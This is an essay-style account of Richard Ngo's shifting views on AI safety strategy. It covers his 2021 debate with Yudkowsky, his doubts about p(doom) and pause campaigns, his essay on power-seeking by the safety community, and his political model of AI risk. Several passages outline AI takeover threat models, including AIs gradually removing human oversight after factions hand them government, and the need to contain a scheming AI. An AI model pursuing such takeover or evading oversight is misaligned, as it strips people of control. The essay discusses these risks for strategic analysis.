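# Richard Ngo's move from doom and EA strategy to a political view of AI safety

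## Ngo's earlier views, and his doubts about doom and a pause

Richard Ngo researches and writes about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, which he left in 2024 to work independently. Since 2023 he has questioned how people who fear an AI catastrophe think about strategy, and argued that power, legitimacy, coalitions and political ideas matter as much as technical plans. Many who disagree with him also fear such a catastrophe.

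The fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Ngo calls the firms trying to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AGI companies. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while capabilities research makes them more capable. The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe. Much of its money and many of its people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some members reason within a doom framing, meaning that they think, feel and plan from the starting point that AI will likely kill or disempower humanity. Some also campaign for a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI.

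### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Ngo trained in computer science and philosophy and has moved back and forth between them since. He was a research engineer at DeepMind, where he worked with Jan Leike on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In an interview from about early 2026, he told the physicist and *Manifold* podcast host Steve Hsu that people at DeepMind had been more confused than he expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments for existential risk rested on. Around 2020 he left DeepMind to start a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. After a year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recruited him as an in-house futurist, and he worked at the company from 2021 to 2024. By then he had spent years in EA, but he has since written that he has disengaged from it.

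Ngo's best-known work from this period is the report "AGI Safety from First Principles". Daniel Filan interviewed him about its reasoning in March 2022, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo admitted that his definition of AGI only points at something nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail. He still took the prospect seriously. He argued that once neural networks use as much computing power as a human brain, or as all human brains together, a sceptic needs a specific reason to expect them to fall far short of what those brains can do. On timing, he deferred to Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, whose median forecast was around 2045 or 2050.

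Ngo thought past predictions about technology had erred in both directions. The Wright brothers predicted that the aeroplane was fifty years away about two years before they built one, but people fifty years ago also expected far more from rockets and nuclear power than they got. These examples mainly left him "pretty uncertain". He was more confident that governments would react slowly, as they had to global warming and even the coronavirus, so he wanted preparation to begin early.

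### The debate with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Ngo wrote a document setting out his case to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AGI to kill everyone if people build it soon. The two published it with comments from Yudkowsky and a few other researchers.

Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought that misaligned AGI could end in catastrophe, but they disagreed about how much AI could do before it became dangerous. Programs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft while remaining useless for almost anything else, and Ngo expected that pattern to last until AI was superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved at the time, before the world ended. He could not imagine one designing nanomachinery for protein-built factories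 to make before then, and he thought it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery would give anyone the power to change humanity's position. He also did not accept that an AI that only writes plans is safe, since anyone can turn it into an agent by connecting its output to a motor. If Ngo was right, people would have a long time to learn alignment on strong but limited tools, whereas Yudkowsky's view implied that they would get little useful practice before they had to succeed at aligning a dangerous AI.

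Much of the argument was about chimpanzees. Human and chimp brains are very similar, and the two species split recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans do science. As Ngo understood him, Yudkowsky took this as evidence that general intelligence arrives in a sharp jump. Ngo answered that evolution had never selected chimps for technology, because they had no culture in which knowledge could accumulate. AIs learn from human culture from the start, he argued, so they don't have to make that leap. Beth Barnes, a commenter, doubted the comparison. She wrote that predicting the world and influencing it may be much more similar than surviving among chimps and doing science.

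Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed account of what AI systems still lacked but would not publish it, because a correct description would help people build AGI. He and Ngo did not resolve the point. Ngo conceded that his own view, that there is a continuum from pattern-matching to intelligence, was partly hindsight, and that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models.

Ngo thought that a catastrophe, if one happened, would probably come from AGIs that learn mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error without a bounded task. He thought such AGIs were a long way off, because long-term feedback from the real world comes slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky did not expect environments to be much of a bottleneck.

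Ngo also thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID. He expected examples of misaligned AI to accumulate, and he thought problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer. He considered this a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed, though on reflection he granted that it could not fully justify his optimism.

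Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more about a ban, with Ngo the more hopeful in 2021 about what it would take for states to stop AI. Ngo had offered what he labelled "wild speculations" about how much effort various measures would take, and Yudkowsky took him to mean that banning AI would be about as easy as banning chemical weapons. Yudkowsky called that "politically crazy talk", arguing that nobody was making fortunes from chemical weapons and that an AI ban would need credible threats of force against former allies. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed that AI would be much harder to ban but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, and Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards his view.

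### Fear, and the trouble with p(doom)

On 15 May 2023 Ngo posted *From fear to excitement*, the first of a twelve-part series. He argued that fear is a poor guide. Running from a danger leads to a goal when both lie on one line, but most choices have many more dimensions, so someone who only moves away from what they fear can spend years on a degree or a career they do not want. He added that fear is still useful for getting people started, so long as they leave it behind later. One reader connected this with psychologists' work on avoidance and approach motivation, then corrected the reference to a review in which avoidance is sometimes the better motive.

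The post is about private life and contains no argument about AI, but Ngo expressed the same worry to Hsu. He said he did not want people trying to shape the world while "paralyzed by fear" or deep in pessimism, because it is hard to do anything useful in that state. He also wondered whether he should sound gloomier than he feels to convey what he believes.

People in the field often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Ngo finds the number ill-defined. Someone in 1500 could not have forecast the date of the Industrial Revolution because they didn't know what it was, and people forecasting doom have the same problem. It is unclear whether doom includes a future in which humanity lives contentedly in the solar system but never reaches other galaxies, or one in which humanity has uploaded its minds to computers. Ngo said that understanding doom well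 enough to give it a probability would be halfway to preventing it.

Ngo did not want anyone to take comfort from this. When Hsu suggested speaking of a "tail risk", a small chance of disaster that even an optimist should want to reduce, Ngo rejected that as well, because it assumes that the world otherwise carries on as normal. He expects the world to go "haywire", for good or ill. He thinks people who hear of a small risk add a few safeguards, whereas people who hear that everything is about to change may consider something more fundamental. He also thinks campaigners who talk about bioweapons because outsiders grasp them easily may get the wrong remedy, since the obvious defence against terrorists is to concentrate power, which makes it easier for an AI to seize.

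Despite these doubts, Ngo described himself as "much more sympathetic" to Yudkowsky than to people who complain that caution is holding up utopia. The core argument, that one should be extremely careful when building something smarter than oneself, seems solid to him, and the attempts to rebut it seem poor. He thinks it justifies spending his career on the problem but is too abstract to justify Yudkowsky's confidence. A version detailed enough to prove things about would specify which goals an AI might acquire and which of them are dangerous, and would take researchers most of the way to a solution. He also suspects that Yudkowsky reasons as though the list of hypotheses were complete, when the right one may not have occurred to anyone.

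When asked for a plausible route to disaster, Ngo described a political one, in which factions in the United States or China, caught in a domestic conflict, hand more and more of government over to AIs. The AIs gradually reduce human oversight and take control, without any single moment at which people lose it.

### What he has said about a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) records that the letter drew over 30,000 signatories and heartfelt criticism from many people in AI policy. Yudkowsky called for a far more drastic halt in *Time*, and accepted some risk of nuclear exchange to enforce it.

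In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, posted on 1 April, Ngo discussed how policy statements are misread and took no side on either proposal. He argued that philosophers who call one outcome worse than another are only ranking them, but that in politics listeners hear an endorsement of bringing about the lesser evil. A speaker who calls a war less bad than some other disaster therefore seems to call for war. Ngo urged people to spell out their constraints, and above all to distinguish lawful force by legitimate authorities from violence by individuals. One reader defended Yudkowsky by saying that many people cannot hold a conditional sentence in mind. Another replied that five minutes' thought would have shown which sentences would cause trouble.

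Ngo came closest to arguing against a pause in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in September 2023, when the EA Forum held a debate on the question. He sketched two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it resembles early hacker culture. It attracts the brightest young researchers because its members understand the newest models best, and it has competent people ready to staff the institutions when the public demands regulation. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away the most capable, treats depression as proof of seriousness, and obstructs good alignment research much as environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. He thought "pause AI" advocacy risked pushing the community towards the second future, though he said he had caricatured both and that campaigning for strong governance could be valuable.

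In the thread that followed, Ngo wrote that he too would like AI development to go more slowly and that his message was not "stop advocating for pauses", so citing this as opposition to a pause overstates his position. He was asking campaigners to think about their effect on the community's culture. He did oppose one commenter's hypothetical of a worldwide ban on all AI experiments until most veteran researchers had settled on a safe plan, even if that took decades. He compared it to asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments. He also disliked the phrase "we all die", which he thought nobody could assert with justified confidence, and he denied that anyone knew alignment to be a harder technical problem than capabilities.

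Commenters raised good objections. One reversed Ngo's two imagined futures, suggesting that researchers might make small advances too slowly while drawing talent into capabilities work, and that a mass movement might win legislation and huge sums for research, as climate campaigners had. Ngo accepted that his sketches were an appeal to intuition, but answered that alignment is harder to speed up with money than renewable energy is. Another commenter argued that uncertainty about whether alignment or capabilities is easier is itself a reason to slow down, because early alignment does no harm, while capabilities that arrive first may be fatal. Ngo replied that he was disputing only the claim to know which is easier. That does not answer the argument for delay, and nothing in his position seems to refute it. His forecast about culture rested on an analogy and a few anecdotes, such as one about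 a friend whom someone had called "worse than Hitler". He acknowledged that readers on balance disagreed with him.

Ngo also worked at OpenAI at the time, and disclosed this in the post only after a commenter asked him to. In 2026 he wrote that fear of crossing OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there. He did not connect this fear with his earlier writing about a pause, but it is a reason to give more weight to what he has said since leaving.

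Since leaving, he has been warmer towards a pause, which he told Hsu "sounds good" given a good mechanism. He prefers to work on less blunt measures, and he has reservations about who would hold the power to enforce a halt and how to keep them from corruption. He expects public alarm to grow in any case, and thinks it is an open question where people will direct it. PauseAI, an international campaign group whose London protest drew 300 people in 2026, makes a similar forecast and concludes that the movement must exist before the political opening comes. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate American organisation, is harsher on the culture Ngo had praised. In an earlier fundraising post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accuses EAs of watching AI "like a spectator sport".

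Ngo wrote in 2026 that he had no strong opinion on whether it was a good idea to try to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. But he objected to the explanation that the AI safety community wasn't trying because it lacked careful modelling. He thought the reason was more a fear of offending the AGI companies.

He made the same complaint about PauseAI itself. In about September 2026, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the group broke with the leadership of PauseAI US, partly because those leaders attacked people's character, which PauseAI considered at odds with its commitment to nonviolence. Ngo called it absurd to class such criticism as violence, since people need to judge one another's character to cooperate at all. He also thought PauseAI worried too much about alienating the rest of the AI safety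 community, just as that community had worried too much about alienating the AGI companies. Three years earlier, he had feared that pause campaigners would put off capable people.

Yudkowsky replied that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic" to cut the tie, though he did not endorse every reason it gave. Another commenter proposed that organisations say only what they can verify about a company's conduct and leave judgements of character to individuals, because members tend to repeat their organisation's statements as a party line.

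## The argument that seeking influence provokes resistance

In 2023 Ngo worried about what pause campaigns would do to the culture of the AI safety community. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he turned to how the community looks from outside. He argued that the community seeks power to an unusual degree, that people resist anyone who does so, and that struggles over AI would become harder to win. He posted the essay in July on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular in the community, and it received more than a hundred comments on LessWrong. He kept it abstract because the subject was sensitive, and said he mainly wanted people to notice these dynamics.

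### Power, whatever the motive

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. People can seek power in this sense without being selfish, and they may be right to, since getting anything done takes some power. But outsiders can't easily check people's stated reasons, and sincere altruists often do the same things as people who are merely ambitious.

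His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AIs get their values, favouring people who already worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants, withholding research and models from release, and recruiting students, some still in high school.

Ngo thought the AI safety community sought influence more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members are more consequentialist, meaning they judge actions by their results, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result soon notices that power would help. They feel more urgency and responsibility, because many expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. They also focus on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young, its subject is abstract, and its founders shaped it that way. In the comments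 he added a fourth reason, the community's rapid growth.

One commenter found the vocabulary loaded and imagined someone being told that going to a networking event was a "power-seeking move". Ngo replied that this was an example of the paradox of the heap. Just as one grain of sand is not a heap, he argued, one event is not power-seeking, but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people available is.

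His second claim was that the world has strong defences against power-seeking. People often judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo thought this sensible because those who want power often make up arguments to justify seeking it. He listed several signs of a backlash: public criticism of companies that withhold their models, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, AI ethics researchers asking whose values AIs would serve, and the rise of an accelerationist movement. He thought that damage to a movement's reputation adds up, and that an us-against-them mindset makes it harder to find out what is true. But he did not advise avoiding criticism above all else, since bad publicity is easy to overrate.

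One commenter disputed the claim by pointing to the Gates Foundation, which seeks money from other billionaires, influences the development of technology and sometimes lobbies governments. If the world tolerates that, how a group seeks influence may matter more than how much it seeks. Another commenter joked about a future post on society's defences against people who focus on legitimacy, with its own list of attacks. The joke raises a serious objection, because a list of attacks on a movement cannot show that power-seeking provoked them.

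Third, Ngo claimed that power-seeking strategies would become riskier. People who take AGI seriously early can invest money, time and connections to gain far more power later if AI keeps growing in importance. He thought they had faced few rivals so far because few people believed that control over AI was worth fighting for. As that changed, he expected people who are extremely good at winning power struggles to join in.

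### The trouble with trying to make sure

Ngo recommended paying more attention to legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated after AGI arrives. This work looks much less like a bid for power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI. Nearly everyone stands to be displaced by AGI, and people will take it more seriously as it gets closer, but those in charge will still need to respond sensibly when events are confusing and stressful.

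In a comment on the EA Forum, Lukas Gloor partly agreed but thought that failing to take AI risk seriously was itself evidence of incompetence, more so for machine learning scientists than for policy people in Washington. Ngo replied that people who do take it seriously usually lack a different kind of competence, because people who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously tend to be worse at operating in complex, fast-moving situations.

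Ngo later added a third recommendation, to stop believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, which he thought might be the most important in practice. Anyone with that job, he argued, needs a plan that works whatever other people do. Since others might be unreasonable enough to wreck the plan, the planner tries to control them, and they resist. This makes the planner more worried and leads to more attempts at control, which also backfire. Ngo thought nobody should be in this mindset except perhaps the US president. Everyone else should make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates, and he expected more people to join the coalition as AI became more capable. In the comments he attributed the urge to ensure outcomes to an "internal alarm bell", similar to his criticism of fear as a guide a year earlier.

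Ngo also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a proposal should be useless in, say, 20% of the scenarios its designers fear, or should leave a fifth of the work to others, because covering the last fifth provokes disproportionate pushback.

Will Aldred suggested that AI safety advocates could become better at winning power struggles. He admitted this was uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. Another commenter expected neither legitimacy nor competent decision-makers to help much, and thought success would need something closer to "our" people in power. Someone replied that this view came from overestimating the likelihood of doom, and that the same overestimate had forced Yudkowsky to the same conclusion. The real disagreement seems to be about how likely doom is. Leaving a fifth of the danger to others is reasonable if they will take it seriously in time, as Ngo has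 expected since 2021, but reckless otherwise.

### Open weights and the accelerationists

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want technology, especially AGI, to advance as fast as possible. When a commenter asked how power-seeking by AI safety advocates could have produced e/acc, Ngo gave open source as the link. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Some AI safety advocates oppose this for very capable models because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

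In his account, e/acc began as scattered anonymous Twitter users. When AI safety advocates attacked open source, the accelerationists rallied to defend it, and having an enemy helped turn them into an organised political force. He thought hostility to open source was "perhaps the single biggest driver" of this change. He called it a "massive own goal" for the sake of short-term wins that would not matter in the long run, and warned that it might lead directly to a Trump White House strongly opposed to regulating AI.

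Ngo's evidence was mostly what he had seen and heard. He had come across e/acc flags that adapted the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He had also talked to principled libertarians who had no interest in internet memes but moved towards e/acc because they too opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. For comparison, he noted that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade before it organised against them. Discontent can last for years without becoming a movement, and it could instead have turned into support for a politician like Vivek Ramaswamy, who favours innovation and dislikes regulation but has no strong views on AI.

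A commenter named Akash thought a clash was coming anyway, because accelerationists support open source as a means to faster progress and would have fought any rule that slowed AI down. Even if nobody had mentioned open source and SB 1047 had never existed, someone would eventually have proposed a policy for them to organise against. Akash asked for more evidence that AI safety had caused the shift. Ngo said he could think of nothing legible and was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps.

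Joe Collman allowed for hindsight bias but suspected that the opposition had been highly likely. He doubted that a narrowly defined AI safety community could have kept others from calling open source dangerous, since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had long ago compared open source to giving everyone nuclear weapons. In a later EA Forum thread, Mike Levine argued that power-seeking had only "activated and organized" latent opposition from commercial interests and from ideological dislike of any oversight. He thought the industry's political operatives would attack EA whenever it helped them win, whether or not EA sought influence. As evidence of bad faith, he pointed out that they had used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, to accuse the New York politician Alex Bores of being too close to Palantir.

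Ngo's narrower advice for the future was that people whose typical doom scenario involves big labs or governments should basically ignore open source. He compared designing policy around hacker collectives to putting out candles while the house is on fire. He expected governments, the public and even the labs to want regulation within a few years, unless advocates had made it toxic by turning it into a referendum on open source. A commenter objected that the largest supplier of open weights was Meta, whose newest model rivalled the best available. This is a problem for Ngo's advice, because rules for the largest developers would have covered open source whether or not the people writing them wanted that fight. Another commenter agreed that the movement had picked the fight too early, but thought it might still be necessary, because containing a scheming AI could depend on a lab keeping control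 of it.

Both sides relied only on impressions and plausible motives. Ngo makes a good case that particular proposals gave the accelerationists their slogans and some of their allies, but he does not show that the opposition would have stayed small without those proposals.

### Comparisons with OpenAI and with environmentalism

Ngo did not mention in the essay that he worked at OpenAI, although his profile did. One critic thought OpenAI sought more power than any group in history, and found it glaring that Ngo would call others power-seeking while working there. Another thought he was sincere but compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking. Such advice may be useful, but readers should know who the adviser works for.

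Ngo added a disclosure and accepted that employees may, consciously or not, filter out ideas that could get them into trouble. He also added a note that AGI companies are strongly power-seeking too, and explained that he had focused on AI safety because people already expect companies to seek power. The critic replied that much of what Ngo had listed as power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring that power.

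This objection still applies despite the disclosure. If AI safety advocates give up influence, the companies may keep it, and the essay does not address that drawback. Ngo later admitted that he had been afraid to cross OpenAI's executives, which makes it more plausible that his job affected what he chose to criticise. By 2026 he was attacking the AGI companies directly. Still, whether a movement can provoke resistance does not depend on who points it out.

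A commenter also challenged Ngo's comparison with other movements, asking whether he was sure that the Sierra Club, the Club of Rome or the Fabian Society had sought less power. Ngo replied that he had written only "most other advocacy groups", and that demanding certainty here was unfair. The commenter answered that talk of consequences and urgency might be only a local way of speaking, and that a person with a limited task, such as designing one safe system, has reason to use as few resources as possible. Environmentalists had their own elite clubs and deadlines, and the commenter linked their movement to mass sterilisations, which went far beyond anything AI safety had done. Measuring the difference would take "an army of sociologists". No such measurement exists, so the word "unusual" in Ngo's first claim rests on his judgement. His warning about backlash does not depend on the comparison,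 since a movement of average ambition can also provoke resistance.

Environmentalism is another test of that warning, but commenters disagreed about what it shows. One thought the backlash against environmentalism was largely inevitable, because its whole point is to make polluters pay and nobody likes new costs. Another replied that hardliners had made the backlash worse by demanding measures with small benefits and large perceived burdens.

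### Lightcone, MIRI and the pivotal act

Because the essay named no organisations, one commenter feared that readers would agree with it and assume it was about somebody else. Several readers argued that Ngo had defined the community too broadly. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that Lightcone was not very structurally power-seeking. He also defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though less confidently. He denied that either organisation shared a power base with most EA alignment people in Berkeley, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy's main backer had barred it from funding Lightcone.

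Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist, "I have nothing to do with the Baptists." Outsiders see people who mix socially and support many of the same policies. People usefully speak of "big tech" as a power base even though its companies compete ferociously. He proposed judging such cases by how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they share. He agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in AI safety, but did not say the same of MIRI, which by then was campaigning for policies that would strongly centralise power.

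Habryka replied that Ngo underestimated the hostility. He had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform EA, had urged that various people be fired, and had taken steps to get the EA community to shut down. At least one reader became less inclined to lump Lightcone in with the rest. Habryka's evidence makes it hard to treat the field as one actor with one strategy. It is weaker evidence against the prediction of backlash, because outsiders who can't tell the factions apart will blame all of them.

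The longest dispute was about MIRI's past plans for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The usual example is melting all the world's GPUs. A commenter called interstice wrote that, until recently, MIRI had basically planned to obtain a godlike AI and take over the world. Others found this misleading, since the idea was to use no more power than the act required and to leave governments in place. One commenter replied that private citizens who tried it would have to start with terrorism and might soon need an insurrection, because their government would try to take the system from them.

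Habryka thought it mattered who was supposed to act, because someone who asks the US government to use AI in this way gains almost no power by asking. He had only seen MIRI discuss what the holder of a frontier model should do. A commenter countered with a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky said of building a friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Habryka compared using MIRI's earliest plans against it to judging people by their high-school essays. One commenter said that MIRI planned until about 2016 to build an AI that would optimise the universe according to humanity's idealised wishes, that it then planned to build a limited AI for a pivotal act, and that from about 2021 it turned to campaigning for a worldwide ban on large training runs.

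Ngo said the whole debate missed his point, which was that MIRI had been trying to accumulate a lot of power while promising to use it well, and that such promises do little to reassure outsiders. He conceded that this kind of power was too weird to provoke much resistance beyond some accusations that MIRI was a cult. The concession weakens his second claim. If a plan to disable the world's chips drew less resistance than a dispute over downloadable models, then resistance depends much more on what outsiders notice and take seriously than on how much power a group seeks.

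### The later verdict on polarisation

LessWrong users vote each year on which older posts have lasted. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters in the round that covered Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. One reviewer scored the essay at zero without disputing its facts. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially into opposing political camps, so any issue that becomes prominent will also become polarised unless the country changes its electoral system, for instance by adopting proportional voting. In the reviewer's view, AI safety advocates can't bring about that change, and they need public attention to pass laws, so they must accept the polarisation that comes with it. The reviewer therefore considered the essay "basically irrelevant" to what advocates should do.

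The reviewer mostly asserted this link between prominence and polarisation rather than demonstrating it, but Ngo forecast in a 2025 talk that AI would polarise. His advice also had a purpose beyond avoiding a partisan fight. If the parties do divide over AI, people who share the community's fears will hold office only some of the time, which is another reason to care whether the people in office the rest of the time are competent.

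## A political account of AI risk, and its turn to the right

Ngo's advice about legitimacy did not cover what a safety movement should do once the whole country is arguing about AI. He began to answer that question in 2024, in *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety*. He expected that as AI advanced, risks that seemed speculative would become common sense, so he thought the main job was to help people act on that common sense when it arrived. Researchers had to understand how models think and behave, and institutions had to be able to take in what the researchers learned.

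Ngo feared that institutions could not change their positions because of preference falsification, in which people publicly support views they privately doubt. When someone contradicts the party line, even people who agree feel pressure to condemn them, so an institution can keep a belief that few of its members hold. His examples were dictators who stay in power when almost nobody privately supports them, and the Democrats, whom he accused of hiding evidence of Joe Biden's mental decline. He worried that preference falsification had already locked Washington into hostility to China.

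Ngo thought shocks could break such a consensus. He predicted a growing number of "holy shit" moments and wanted people to have sensible bipartisan proposals ready for them. The proposals would also have to survive the scramble for power that would follow each shock, and he admitted he did not know how to achieve that.

Ngo thought one factor would be the AI that governments use. A truthful assistant could make it easier to break a false consensus, but central control over government AIs could help maintain a single narrative. He calls this the problem of governance with AI, as opposed to governing AI from outside, and he compared its historical importance to writing the US constitution.

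### Three waves and a warning from environmentalism

Ngo expanded on these ideas shortly before the 2024 US election, in a talk at the EA Global conference in Boston. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves and matched each with a branch of ethics.

In the first wave, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out big ideas on sites like LessWrong. They needed to question what others took for granted, and to be consequentialists looking for the largest possible impact. In the second wave, they founded organisations and made risky bets, hoping for a few huge successes. That required deontology, meaning firm rules such as not lying, because people who are building something keep finding ways a little deceit would help. Ngo's extreme example was the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to EA.

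Ngo dated the third wave from around the time FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared, when the movement began to affect national politics. Unlike a failed start-up, a bad law can do enormous harm, so people have to make sure their impact is positive as well as big. Rules are also hard to apply in politics because it has few clear lines. He concluded that the third wave needs virtue ethics, meaning doing the right things for the right reasons. He did not want people driven by guilt or "heroic responsibility" in charge of anything sensitive.

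He again used environmentalism as a warning. He now claimed that environmentalists had caused climate change by opposing nuclear power, and that they had also obstructed clean energy, geoengineering and golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He asked the audience to take this at about 80% strength, and credited the movement with steering money into solar power. He could imagine AI safety doing similar damage. Restrictions on open source might slow research into how models work, badly designed rules might hinder safety techniques, and centralised power over AI might make an AI takeover easier.

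One commenter agreed that the nuclear restrictions were foolish but replied that oil, gas and coal companies had caused climate change. That is a fair correction, and a 20% discount is too small to account for it. The warning still holds, since it requires only that well-meant restrictions can backfire badly. Raemon, another commenter, agreed with much of the talk but thought that advice to be virtuous was too vague. He thought environmentalists had lacked particular virtues, so it matters a lot which ones a movement has. Ngo recommended adaptability and truth-seeking, but he did not show that either would have prevented the environmentalists' mistakes.

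### Talent, bureaucracy and a disputed graph

Ngo wanted the community to think more about the forces that will shape the next few decades, and offered a two-factor model. He told the audience to come up with something better rather than believe it.

The first factor is that technology greatly increases the returns to talent. By Ngo's figures, the telephone took about 900 months to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT's bar on the same chart was almost too short to see. An engineer at Google can make a change that reaches a billion people at once. The second factor is that bureaucracy is growing without limit. Ngo showed a chart in which the number of pages of regulation added each year rises in a straight line, so the total rises quadratically. He argued that bureaucracies are built to spread blame, so nobody inside one ever takes a stand.

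He used the two factors to explain the culture wars. People on the left resent the billionaires whom technology has made so rich, people on the right resent the small urban elites who shape a whole country's culture, and neither side has found a way to stop what it resents.

Some of the data was weak. Ngo's transcript marks his graph of government employment as incorrect. His graph of government spending put it at around half of GDP, and a reader pointed out that official figures for US federal spending looked very different. Ngo thought state spending explained only part of the discrepancy.

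The most damaging correction concerned Europe. Ngo showed a graph in which the US economy had grown much faster than the EU's, and said this was "basically down to regulation". A commenter on the EA Forum replied that population growth explained most of the gap. Between 2000 and 2022 the US economy grew 55% and the EU's 35%, but the US population grew by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%. With the EU's population growth, the US economy would have grown 36% (1.55 / 1.2 × 1.05 = 1.36), almost the same as the EU economy did.

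Output per person also depends on how much people work, so that did not settle the matter. A second commenter cited sources reporting that European productivity had fallen further behind since 1995 while employment rates had converged, so the two trends cancelled out. The Draghi report on Europe's economy attributes 72% of the gap in GDP per person to productivity and 28% to hours worked.

The first commenter then compared the sources and found that they mostly agree about the present. German workers produce about as much as Americans, and the EU as a whole reaches about 82% of the US level. In the 1990s, the EU was at 74% of the US level in one source and 95% in another, so Europe has either caught up somewhat or fallen well behind. The commenter later traced the conflict to prices. Some series value old output at a later year's prices. Computer chips that were expensive when American firms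 made them then count for very little, which makes Europe's past look better by comparison. Series that use each year's prices show a fairly steady gap, but they also have distortions.

Ngo's graph therefore doesn't support his claim about regulation. The claim may hold in some form for southern Europe, where productivity has stagnated, but in Germany there is barely a productivity gap that labour law could have caused.

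### Anarchy or concentrated power

In AI safety, the model mainly helps explain why people who all fear AI want opposite things. People who worry about the rising power of talented individuals will see AI risk as anarchy. A few terrorists with a capable AI might build a biological weapon that once required some of the world's best biologists. The natural remedy is central control, which Ngo associated with Democrats and East Coast elites. People who worry about bureaucracy will see AI risk as concentrated power, because whoever controls the AI that everyone uses can shape what a whole country thinks. Their natural remedy is openness and decentralisation, which Ngo associated with Republicans, West Coast elites and Elon Musk. In both views, the dangerous party can be a human or an AI.

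Ngo thought both fears were reasonable, though he leaned towards the second and thought a Republican victory in 2024 would probably be better. But each side's remedy increases the other side's fear. He pointed to the US constitution as an attempt to prevent both anarchy and tyranny, and argued that the more AI matters, the more its regulation should resemble a constitution. He wanted checks and balances that both camps could trust, not just an agency with a veto over new models. He suggested that AI inside government might help, for example by giving a neutral opinion in a political conflict, but said he did not yet know what this would look like.

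A commenter on the EA Forum objected to how Ngo had sorted the parties, arguing that the American left has campaigned for years against the unaccountable power of technology companies, has revived antitrust law to break them up, and distrusts the security agencies' ties to firms like Palantir. In the commenter's view, people with these concerns mostly dismiss AI safety for now, but could become its allies against the companies. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but replied that the last election had set insiders against outsiders, that insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state, and that the people he knew who worked on AI governance inside government were the ones most worried about anarchy. The objection still complicates his model, because fear of concentrated power can mean fear of the state or fear of companies, and the two call for different coalitions.

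Ngo had said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and to decentralise control over information. Another, angrier commenter called this an obvious lie on Musk's part, citing news reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been blocking unfavourable claims about him. xAI blamed a new employee. Ngo found this plausible, but Oliver Habryka of Lightcone offered an even bet that Musk would clearly endorse censorship of critics within a year. Ngo said he basically agreed, and that he should have separated a group's political platform from what its members really want. He revised his description of the motive to decentralising power "until you're in a position where you can centralize power yourself", then added that this was probably a little too cynical. The concession matters because a constitutional bargain between the camps depends on each side being sincere about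 its aims.

Others also emphasize institutions, but without Ngo's theory of left and right. Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues that aligned AI would still be dangerous in reckless hands, just as nuclear weapons threaten everyone even though they work as intended. Casper wants the community to build government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness. One commenter answered that technical alignment is also necessary and that the two kinds of work do not compete. Another thought the challenge would last a few decades at most, because far more intelligent systems would transform the institutions. Ngo also expects AI to remake government, and he shares Casper's doubt that technical work is enough.

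### The forecast and the polls

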